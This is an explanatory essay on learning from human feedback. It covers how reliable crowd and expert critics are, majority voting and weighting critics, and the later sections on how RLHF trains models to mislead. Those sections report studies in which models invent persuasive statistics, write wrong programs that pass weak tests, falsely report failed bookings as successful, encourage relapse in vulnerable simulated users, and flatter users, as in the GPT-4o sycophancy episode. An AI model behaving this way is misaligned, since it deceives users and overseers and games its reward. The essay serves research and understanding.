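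Workers and specialists gave the clips the same average score, 14.34, but they gave high and low scores to different clips. The specialists' scores for single clips ranged from 7.5 to 19.5, while the workers' averages ranged only from 12.8 to 15.6. The workers' range was narrower partly because an average of 30 people's scores varies less by chance than an average of two. The correlation between the clip scores and the detailed checklist is more informative. It was 0.19 for the workers and 0.76 for the specialists, where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly.

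Eight operations are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. The workers' true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.79, and the specialists' from 0.12 to 0.95. The same specialists also filled in the checklist, so the 0.76 partly measures whether they agreed with themselves. The specialists' scores did not rise with the surgical team's experience, but they were lower when the patient lost more blood (a correlation of −0.81). Blood loss doesn't depend on anybody's opinion, so this correlation is the best evidence here that the specialists saw something real. The workers' scores had a weaker correlation with blood loss, −0.39, which could easily be due to chance.

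A crowd can probably tell who handles pegs clumsily, but neither study gives hospitals a reason to let a crowd decide who is ready to operate. The surgeons in these videos were also not trying to impress laypeople, whereas training a program on the crowd's scores would in effect optimise it to do so.

### Readers of fiction

General readers may differ from experts about what fiction is well written, even though they cannot be wrong about what they enjoy. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American writing programmes and three AI models to imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

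Chakrabarty and colleagues first had the models work only from instructions and examples. Their reported odds ratios imply that trained readers preferred the AI's passage for writing quality in about 27% of pairs, and general readers in about 57%. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, trained readers preferred the AI's passages 58% of the time and general readers 70%. The gap between the groups narrowed from about 30 percentage points to 12 but remained statistically significant.

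The general readers hardly agreed with one another. On the first set of passages, their kappa for quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers. Their choices still don't look like noise, which would have favoured the AI's passages half the time. Even a slight preference in each reader can make the majority's choice highly predictable. If 101 readers each independently chose the AI's passage with a probability of 57%, the majority would choose it about 92% of the time.

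The readers' written reasons help explain the difference. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) collected them from the 28 writers and 131 lay judges. The lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often preferred a passage because it was easier to follow. The writers discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and devices such as imagery.

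Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) argue in *The Reader is the Metric* that lay readers may have different taste from experts rather than worse judgement. They took 1,471 stories and 101 readers' verdicts from five earlier collections, and trained a separate model to predict each reader's choices from features such as sentence length and range of vocabulary. The readers fell into two groups. The mostly lay group gave most weight to readability and rich language, while the mostly expert group cared more about how themes developed and how the emotional tone changed.

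If that is right, lay readers have what Coyne calls authority over what they enjoy, and averaging their judgements with the experts' would produce a standard that neither group holds. But differences in taste can't explain the whole disagreement. Trained readers marked down passages with the habits of AI prose, including a high density of clichés, and a reader who hasn't met a cliché before can't recognise it as one. The trained readers may also be biased, because the same 28 people, with much the same education, wrote the human passages.

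### Patients, clients and persuasive advice

People's preferences are a much weaker guide to quality in medicine, because a patient may like an answer that would harm her. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 questions that people had asked doctors online and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians judged 44% of the model's answers doubtful or wrong. In three experiments, a total of 300 non-experts then read a mix of doctors' answers, accurate AI answers and inaccurate AI answers.

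The non-experts rated the inaccurate AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and were about as willing to follow them. They also could not tell who had written an answer, guessing correctly only 50% to 53% of the time. For inaccurate AI answers, they were about as confident when they guessed wrong (an average of 4.02 out of 5) as when they guessed right (3.94). A system learning from such critics therefore cannot filter out bad verdicts by asking them how sure they are.

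The model in that experiment is now old, and recent models make fewer mistakes. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions from a medical forum. Five physicians found clear differences between the three in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, and rated ChatGPT best. Ten laypeople rated all three about equally good, but they were asked different questions, about whether an answer was trustworthy, easy to understand and easy to act on. They also had less to catch, since the physicians found invented facts in fewer than 1% of the answers. The ChatGPT answers that the physicians rated more accurate and complete were harder for the laypeople to understand. A program that learned from ratings of clarity might therefore learn to leave out information that a patient needs.

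In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, physicians and patients compared doctors' advice on inflammatory bowel disease with ChatGPT's. The physicians judged the doctors' answers more accurate, while the patients judged ChatGPT's slightly more accurate. Both groups thought ChatGPT's answers were more complete. Anyone can see that an answer is long and thorough, so patients may take these qualities as signs of accuracy.

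Lay ratings can also be so generous that they carry almost no information. In *Exploring ChatGPT effectiveness in addressing direct patient queries on colorectal cancer screening*, ten patients rated the chatbot's answers trustworthy in 100% of cases, while experts' average accuracy scores ranged from 3.7 in the worst scenarios to 4.3 in the best. A sample of ten patients proves little by itself, but a reward model trained on their ratings could not have learned which answers were better.

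People's ratings also depend on who they think wrote the answer. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, a large online sample rated a chatbot's answers above physicians' for quality, trust and empathy. The participants found the most empathy in chatbot answers that the researchers had attributed to a physician.

Patients do not always prefer a chatbot's replies to a physician's. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients judged both kinds of reply to messages from people with cancer. They found the chatbot and the physicians equally trustworthy for general education about the disease. For medical decisions, they rated 49% of the chatbot's replies as slightly trustworthy or worse, compared with 7% of the physicians'. Patients can evidently see some differences when the subject is serious, although their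 ratings alone do not establish which replies were correct.

Similar uncertainty applies to legal advice. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), laypeople who did not know the source were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on lawyers'. In a separate experiment, participants told the two apart more often than chance, but far from perfectly. The lawyers and the model were free to write at any length and in any style, so plainer or more confident wording may partly explain the preference. Willingness to act is also a form of approval, and a client can approve of advice that would lose her case.

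### Specialists checking claims in their own fields

Most of these comparisons use experts as the standard, but experts make mistakes too. Huang and colleagues asked doctoral-level specialists to check whether the literature supported individual claims in long research reports written by AI. Each specialist proposed six questions from a field in which they had published as first author, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. Huang and colleagues had hidden some claims with known answers among the others, about four false for every true one. They made most of these hidden claims by changing a real sentence, for example by reversing cause and effect.

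Without help, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They must have misjudged about a quarter of the false claims even if they also misjudged every true one. They knew about the hidden tests and needed to pass them to receive full payment, so laziness probably doesn't explain the errors. Checking one claim properly can take hours, and each report had 40 to check.

So experts can also misjudge work when it is long and the errors are subtle, and some of the measured disagreement between laypeople and experts may come from the experts' mistakes. This does not make lay verdicts more valuable, because a layperson has to check the same 40 claims with less knowledge.

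### What a majority vote can repair

If one critic is unreliable, the obvious remedy is to ask many. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how likely a jury is to reach the right verdict by majority vote. Suppose an odd number n of critics each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that exactly k of them are right is C(n,k) pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k critics out of n. Adding this up for every k greater than n/2 gives the probability that the majority is right.

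With three critics who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 11 critics it is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 about 98%.

The more accurate the critics, the fewer a panel needs. For its majority to be right 98% of the time, a panel needs about 101 critics who are each right 60% of the time, 25 who are right 70% of the time, or nine who are right 80% of the time. When critics are right barely more than half the time, the panel becomes impractically large. The volunteers who watched the prostate operations picked out the experienced surgeon about 51.5% of the time, which may be no better than chance. Even if they were truly that accurate, a majority of 101 such people would be right only about 62% of the time, and reaching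 98% would take nearly 5,000 of them.

Pooling critics' judgements reduces accuracy when each critic is right less than half the time. If each is right 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only 16% of the time. Critics can do worse than chance when good work looks bad to them, as when chess beginners mistake a brilliant sacrifice for a blunder.

All of this assumes that critics make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that 80% of the cups are ordinary, and each critic judges these correctly 70% of the time. The other 20% have a crack that is hard to see from the door, and each critic judges these correctly only 20% of the time. Each critic is still right 60% of the time overall, because 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6.

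| Critics | One critic | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time, independently | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| Right 45% of the time, independently | 45% | 37% | 16% |
| Right 60% of the time on average, but with a shared blind spot | 60% | 74% | 80% |

With 11 critics, the blind spot makes almost no difference. With 101, the majority is right about nearly all the ordinary cups and wrong about nearly all the cracked ones, so it is right 80% of the time, and adding more critics cannot improve on that. The size of the majority doesn't reveal these mistakes either, since about 81 of the 101 critics vote for the wrong answer on a cracked cup, while only about 71 vote for the right answer on an ordinary one.

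Statisticians often describe shared error with a single number, the average correlation ρ between two critics' mistakes. When critics give scores and somebody averages them, n critics are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 101 critics are worth about nine, and even a million would be worth no more than ten.

A reward model pools verdicts in much the same way, even if each attempt has only one critic, because it learns what many verdicts on similar attempts have in common. Collecting more verdicts can largely make up for random errors, but it doesn't remove a bias that the critics share, and the policy then trains on predictions that contain that bias. HuGE reduces this danger by using verdicts only to guide exploration, but most systems that learn from criticism lack this protection.

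### Giving better critics more weight

A simple vote counts a careless critic as much as a careful one. Suppose a panel has one member who is right 90% of the time and two who toss coins. Their majority is right only 70% of the time, so the panel would do better to ignore the other two.

If the critics' accuracies are known and their mistakes are independent, the best weight for each vote on a yes-or-no question is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the critic's accuracy. This comes from applying Bayes' rule as Advise does, but with a separate accuracy for each critic. A critic who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% critic outweighs five 60% critics. A critic who guesses at random gets zero, and one who is right only 40% of the time gets −0.41, so her "good" counts as evidence for "bad".

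Nobody has a single accuracy for everything, however. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, pointed out that reliability depends on both the critic and the question. Researchers often write the formula for comparisons with a factor β, which sets how reliably a critic picks the better attempt. The probability of preferring attempt 1 is then

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R₁ − R₂))).

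When β is 0, the critic is guessing. If one attempt is better by 2 points, a critic with a β of 0.25 chooses it 62% of the time, and a critic with a β of 1 does so 88% of the time. Daniels-Koch and Freedman let β vary from critic to critic and from one pair of attempts to another. The householder might have a high β for cups and a low one for kitchen knives.

They then simulated four critics, each reliable about different situations, and trained programs to balance a pole on a cart and to make a figure walk. When the system chose a critic at random for each question, the programs earned average final rewards of 396 for balancing and 259 for walking. When it always chose the most reliable critic for the question, they earned 756 and 890. The balancing results varied widely over only five runs, but the improvement in walking was large and steady.

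Some questions suited none of the four critics, because they compared attempts from two different critics' specialities. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid such questions by pairing similar attempts. This raised the reward to 950 for walking but lowered it to 580 for balancing, possibly because very similar attempts teach the reward model little. The larger difficulty is that they had programmed the critics themselves and so knew every β, whereas someone would have to estimate it for real people.

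One way to measure critics' reliability is to mix in questions with known answers, as Balsells and colleagues did when they screened online workers. The statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a method in 1979 that needs no known answers. It starts from the consensus, estimates how often each critic departs from it, recalculates the consensus with more weight on the reliable critics, and repeats. But if most of the critics are unreliable, the method can start from a wrong consensus and rate a good critic as unreliable.

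Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate each critic's skill while they train the model that learns from the labels. They assume that a critic with skill s, between 0 and 1, gives the model's answer with weight s and otherwise picks one of the K possible labels at random:

P(label) = s × (the model's probability for that label) + (1 − s) / K

Suppose a critic chooses one of four labels, and the model gives that label a probability of 3%. The formula gives her choice a probability of 5% if her skill is 0.9, and 23% if it is 0.1. Training adjusts the skills to make the observed labels as likely as possible, so a critic who often chooses labels with such low model probabilities ends up with a low skill. Her later labels then have little effect on the model. This works even when each item has only one label, which rules out a majority vote.

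In one test, the model sorted comments by Wikipedia editors into toxic, neutral and healthy. Ghiasvand and colleagues took labels from the 150 workers who agreed most with a trusted set of answers and the 150 who agreed least. A medium-sized model trained on all these labels unchanged reached 70.8% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 66.6% when the majority's choice replaced the individual labels, and to 69.9% with Dawid and Skene's method. REALM reached 73.1%, close to the 74.4% that the same model reached when trained on the trusted answers.

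The mixture of the best and worst workers was deliberately extreme. REALM made no real difference on a collection of emotion labels from trained raters of similar quality. It also has trouble with choices between two options, because a wrong answer from a careful critic looks much like a guess. On one such task, it estimated the skill of a critic who was right 90% of the time at only 0.28. This is a problem for RLHF, where most verdicts are choices between two attempts. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested only small language models and gave each critic a single skill for a whole task, so REALM could not detect that a critic is good at judging tasks with cups but poor at judging tasks with knives.

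A method like this also doesn't remove a bias that critics share. In their simulations, Ghiasvand and colleagues made some critics err in a fixed direction, but the direction was different for each critic. If nine critics judge from the kitchen door and a tenth picks up every cup, the nine will support one another, and the model will learn to predict their verdicts. The tenth critic's verdicts on cracked cups will then look like errors, and she may end up with the lowest estimated skill.

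### Careless and hostile critics

Careless critics do little harm to a large panel's accuracy. If 101 critics are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If ten of them instead answer at random, the majority is still right about 97% of the time, and if 50 do, about 85%.

Hostile critics, who give the wrong answer on purpose, are much more damaging because their votes do not cancel out. Ten of them reduce the majority's accuracy from 98% to about 81%, and 17 reduce it to about 49%, so one hostile critic in six can make the panel no better than chance. So few are needed because the honest critics are only a little better than chance themselves. If each honest critic were right 90% of the time, it would take about 45 hostile critics to have the same effect.

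Some real critics are wrong most of the time. In another collection of Wikipedia comments that Ghiasvand and colleagues used, workers judged whether each comment was a personal attack. One of the 4,048 workers agreed with the trusted answers only 9% of the time. Guessing would have given about 50%, so this worker probably misunderstood the task, mixed up the two answers or answered wrongly on purpose. A system that detected this could reverse the worker's answers, which would then agree with the trusted ones about 91% of the time. REALM cannot do this because the lowest skill in its formula is 0, which stands for guessing.

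A hostile critic who knows about the weighting can exploit it. Suppose a critic wants the arm to leave one brand of cup near the edge of the shelf. She judges 1,000 attempts, lies about the 50 that involve this brand, and judges the rest correctly. Her accuracy is then 95%, which gives her a weight of 2.94. On the cups she lies about, her vote outweighs the combined votes of seven honest critics who are each right 60% of the time.

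## What happens when a program learns to please its critics

RLHF can go wrong even when every critic is honest and careful. Each round of training makes the kinds of attempt that critics approve of more common, including those they approve of by mistake. A critic can therefore become less accurate even if she judges attempts in the same way as before.

### How a good judge becomes a poor one

Suppose a program answers 100 questions. Sixty of its answers are right, 30 are obviously wrong, and 10 are wrong but convincing. The critic approves the right answers and the convincing wrong ones, and rejects the rest. She catches 30 of the 40 errors, and 90 of her 100 verdicts are correct.

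Of the 70 answers she approved, 60 are right, so keeping only those 70 raises accuracy from 60% to 86%. But the ten remaining errors are all of the kind that convinces her, so she will miss every one if she judges the 70 answers again.

If a critic approves every right answer, keeping only the answers she approves changes the accuracy from r to r / (r + c), where r is the share of right answers and c is the share of convincing errors. This can't lower accuracy, because r + c is at most 1, but repeating it after the first pass brings no further improvement.

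Training does more than discard answers, because the program still has to answer the 30 questions it got obviously wrong, and a convincing error may be easier to find than the right answer. Suppose that each question has two options and that the program can bluff by picking one at random and writing a confident defence of it. The critic approves 70% of honest attempts and every bluff. Training therefore makes bluffs more common, even on questions that the program would have answered correctly, until the program only bluffs and gets half of its answers right by luck.

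| | Before training | Only approved answers kept | Program learns to bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 86% | 50% |
| Obviously wrong | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong but convincing | 10% | 14% | 50% |
| Approved by the critic | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Errors the critic misses | 25% | 100% | 100% |

Approval reaches 100% whether accuracy rises to 86% or falls to 50%, so we can't tell from the critic's verdicts which has happened. The outcome depends on whether the program finds right answers or convincing errors more easily. A more capable program may become better at finding both, so we can't predict the outcome from greater capability alone.

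### The first direct test

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF would produce answers that mislead real people when nobody intended it to. In many earlier experiments, programs had exploited a reward in ways any reader would notice, for example by writing barely readable summaries that scored well on an automatic measure. In others, researchers had deliberately trained or instructed a model to mislead.

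The study used two tasks. In the first, a language model received a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had established the right answers. In the second, the model wrote a short program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained with two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit requests and compare two models' answers. For the programming task, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they first watched how people checked programs. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model for passing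 the two easiest of the supplied tests.

Human evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions from each task, without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. Thirty-five people experienced in reading comprehension, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

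| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. With the first reward model, the evaluators ended up wrong on more than half of the answers, which is worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its figures show that the model's errors became more convincing, not just different.

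The evaluators used the full three minutes for the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540), so the result was not due to reduced effort. It also did not come from a few gullible people, since error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the condition. As a further check, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often.

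### What the models learned to do

The models had invented evidence before training too, but it was often irrelevant or made no sense. After training, they invented statistics that persuaded people. One evaluator cited made-up figures as a reason for accepting a wrong answer about academic publishing. The models also picked out phrases from the passage that seemed to support the wrong option. Before training, a model might start by arguing for one option and end up arguing for the other, which gave the error away. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and any mistakes about cause and effect were harder to spot.

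In the programming task, wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the supplied tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but the evaluator caught the untrained model's error and missed the trained model's. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, the small named parts that let a reader check a program piece by piece. Evaluators who could not follow the logic had to rely on their own tests.

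Wen and colleagues also tried to detect incorrect programs from the model's internal activity. Their detector did little better than guessing, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code.

### Hurried judges, easy tests and missing passages

Three minutes was too little time for most people to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model reads). That is around 3,700 English words, or about a quarter of an hour's reading. Evaluators with an hour each would surely have caught more errors. But much of the feedback that companies collect is even quicker. Wen and colleagues note that anonymous users of sites such as Chatbot Arena may spend about a minute on a judgement.

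The judges were also all skilled enough to do the tasks themselves, so the experiment did not test non-experts. Non-experts would probably also miss more errors after the program was trained, but Wen and colleagues did not compare judges of different ability.

Rewarding a program for passing two easy tests imitated the evaluators quite well. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with their verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another and higher than the 0.49 between the verdicts and true correctness. It is still a crude reward, and a developer who had all 34 tests would use them.

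A more damaging criticism came from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who had set out to build on the work. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the original training code cut each passage to about 480 tokens. They had another language model compare the full and shortened versions, and it rated 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

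The model therefore could not work out most of the answers, and it behaved much like the bluffing program in the example above. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the predicted reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. The trained model gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers, whatever the question.

They then gave both the model and the reward model the whole passage, which required a newer small model that could read longer texts. They also told it to reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model and the new instructions, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall, so the decline in the original experiment seems to have depended partly on the older model or its instructions.

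The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and the model could write at most 384 tokens. The output limit may have encouraged dense programs even if their density fooled no one.

Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators cannot read everything either. This is a reasonable defence of restricting what the reward model sees, since it stands in for a hurried critic, but a weaker defence of withholding the passage from the program that has to answer the question. Chandna and colleagues also point out that the original paper mentions neither restriction.

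The new experiments also did not repeat the human study, test the reward model made for the task or retrain the programming model, so the finding that people approved more of those models' wrong answers still stands. But it is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people, because a competent developer would let the model read the passage. The two studies fit the arithmetic of the worked example. Training for approval raised accuracy when the program could find the right answers and made its errors more persuasive when it could not. Both models were small by current standards. Stronger ones can find more right answers, but people will still ask questions that are too hard for whatever model they have.

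### Critics who see only part of what happened

A program can also win approval for a bad attempt by hiding what is wrong with it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot hand trained to grasp objects using people's comparisons of video clips. The hand moved between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers knew it was not holding anything, so they could fix the problem simply, by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

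Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out a general theory of such cases. In their model, the program knows the whole situation, while the critic sees only part of it and fills in the rest from what she believes. Every attempt then has a true value and an apparent value, which is what the critic expects it to be worth given what she saw. For any policy, the averages satisfy

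apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation,

where overestimation is the average amount by which the critic rates attempts too high, and underestimation the average amount by which she rates them too low.

RLHF looks for the policy with the highest apparent value. Suppose it finds policy A, which looks best to the critic, when another policy, B, is truly the best. A then has a higher apparent value than B but a lower true value. By the equation, this is possible only if A leads the critic to overestimate more than B does, or to underestimate less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the greater overestimation *deceptive inflation*, because the policy gains approval by hiding flaws so that its attempts look better than they are. They call the reduced underestimation *overjustification*, because the policy sacrifices true value to make a good impression.

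The householder can run into both. Suppose the arm has a camera in its gripper and can see all round a cup, while she watches from the kitchen door and sees only the front. An intact cup on the shelf is worth 1 point to her, a cracked one −5 because somebody may cut a lip on it, and a cup left on the counter 0.

If she is trusting, she may think that 5% of the cups whose backs she cannot see are cracked. She then values any cup with a good front at 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.7 points. When the arm has a cracked cup, it earns 0.7 points by turning the crack to the wall and nothing by leaving the cup on the counter, so it learns from her approval to hide cracks.

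If she suspects that 20% of them are cracked, the same cup looks worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5, or −0.2 points. Hiding cracks no longer gets her approval, but neither does simply putting a sound cup on the shelf. Suppose the arm can first turn each sound cup slowly in front of her, which proves that the cup is sound but takes enough time to halve its value. She then correctly values the cup at 0.5 points, and her approval teaches the arm to do this with every sound cup. If her estimate is between about 8% and 17%, the arm does both, turning the sound cups in front of her and hiding the cracks in the others.

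In Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant installs software while a person reads its log. The assistant can suppress error messages or print long reports that nobody wants to read. In small simulations, its choice changed at almost exactly the levels of suspicion that the theory predicted. Lang and colleagues also compare overjustification to a doctoral student who has an hour a week with a supervisor and spends all of it describing last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

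The theory applies even if the program intends nothing. The arm hides the crack more often because doing so earned approval, just as it places cups carefully more often because that earned approval. But the theory assumes that the critic's beliefs stay fixed, whereas a real householder might eventually notice that the cups the arm does not turn are the ones that leak. According to Lang and colleagues, the problem disappears if she knows exactly how the program behaves and reasons perfectly about it, which they consider unrealistic.

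Designers who know what the critic sees and believes can correct for some of this. In four simulated cases, ordinary RLHF failed to choose the best policy. A corrected version found it in three of them, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In other cases no correction can work, because critics who want different things would give the same feedback.

### Training on simulated users

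Ordinary users often see less than paid evaluators do. When a chatbot makes a booking, for example, the user sees the chatbot's report but not whether the booking system accepted the request. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in this situation, with other language models playing the users. When the booking failed and the chatbot admitted it, the simulated users tended to give a thumbs-down. The chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they were sure about New York in this weather.

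In another setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs again, and rewarded it for encouraging them. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users behave this way, describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2% from details in the conversation. It encouraged their harmful desires and gave everyone else good advice, so its average behaviour looked fine.

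Adding ordinary safety training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, but it raised the model's scores on safety tests, which made the model look safer than it was. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Williams and colleagues designed these users to be exploitable, and they say that one of their settings, in which the chatbot advised people whether to try something harmful, is unrealistic. The study does not measure how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse, but it shows that good feedback from most users does not protect the others, because a program that can tell people apart can learn to please each kind differently.

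### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case with real users involved GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, two days later, OpenAI had recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

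The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably made things worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

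This account does not show how much of the change came from the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and included fresher data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no measurements.

The account is more informative about why nobody stopped the release. Before a launch, OpenAI gave new models to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. The users who tried this update liked it. Automatic evaluations also looked good, but none of those OpenAI relied on for launch decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call".

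The company therefore used the same kind of verdict to train the model and to check the result. In the worked example, the critic who helped select the answers could no longer find any errors in them, and more critics like her would not have found any either. The testers who objected applied a different standard from the one used in the ratings.

### Why people reward flattery

Evidence that critics favour agreement predates the GPT-4o update. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research by Sharma and colleagues on comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had collected. People were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and training a model to satisfy a reward model sometimes made it less truthful and more agreeable. Ordinary RLHF uses the same kind of comparison, so thumbs-up buttons are not the only source of the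 problem.

The most extensive evidence on advice comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Eleven language models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving somebody or breaking the law. One test used 2,000 posts from a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but on average the models said the poster was not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

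One poster asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the most popular human reply was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

Experiments on the effects of such answers help explain why user tests can miss the problem. In the study's 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with one of two chatbots. The researchers had adjusted one to endorse people's actions about as often as commercial models did, and the other to do so less often. After eight rounds, people who had used the more sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did, and were about half a point less willing to apologise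 or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

Nobody knows who was at fault in those quarrels, so the chatbot may have been right to reassure some of the people. A second experiment, with 804 people, avoided this problem by using written cases in which forum members had agreed that the person was wrong. The sycophantic answers had larger effects there, moving people's judgement of who was right by about two points, and readers again rated them 9% higher. Both experiments measured only what people intended to do just after reading or chatting, so they do not show whether anyone failed to apologise in the end.

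This result is awkward for anyone who wants to train programs on users' ratings. Many people who ask whether they behaved badly want an outside opinion, and a program that earns high ratings by agreeing with them doesn't give one.

### Hearts for a chatbot

The clearest measurements of what happens when a company trains on live reactions come from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the hearts that people can attach to messages from its chatbot. They chose this signal partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week later. About one message in a thousand receives a heart. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would receive one.

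They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but gave the reward for hearts a weight of zero in the first, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. Each version answered at least a million messages from real users. The second received 9.7% more hearts than the first, though allowing for chance, the plausible range is about 1% to 19%. The third received 28% more than the first, or 128 hearts per 100,000 messages compared with 100.

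However, the helpfulness score, which came from a separate reward model trained on feedback from paid annotators, fell by 4% in the second version and 16% in the third. The safety score also fell somewhat in both. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-playing, companionship and conversations about relationships.

It also began saying goodbye too soon. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the first version to 2.0% in the second and 2.8% in the third. People often give a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages with "bye" had been twice as likely to receive one. Training on hearts therefore made the program say "bye" more often. In one case, the third version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. The versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

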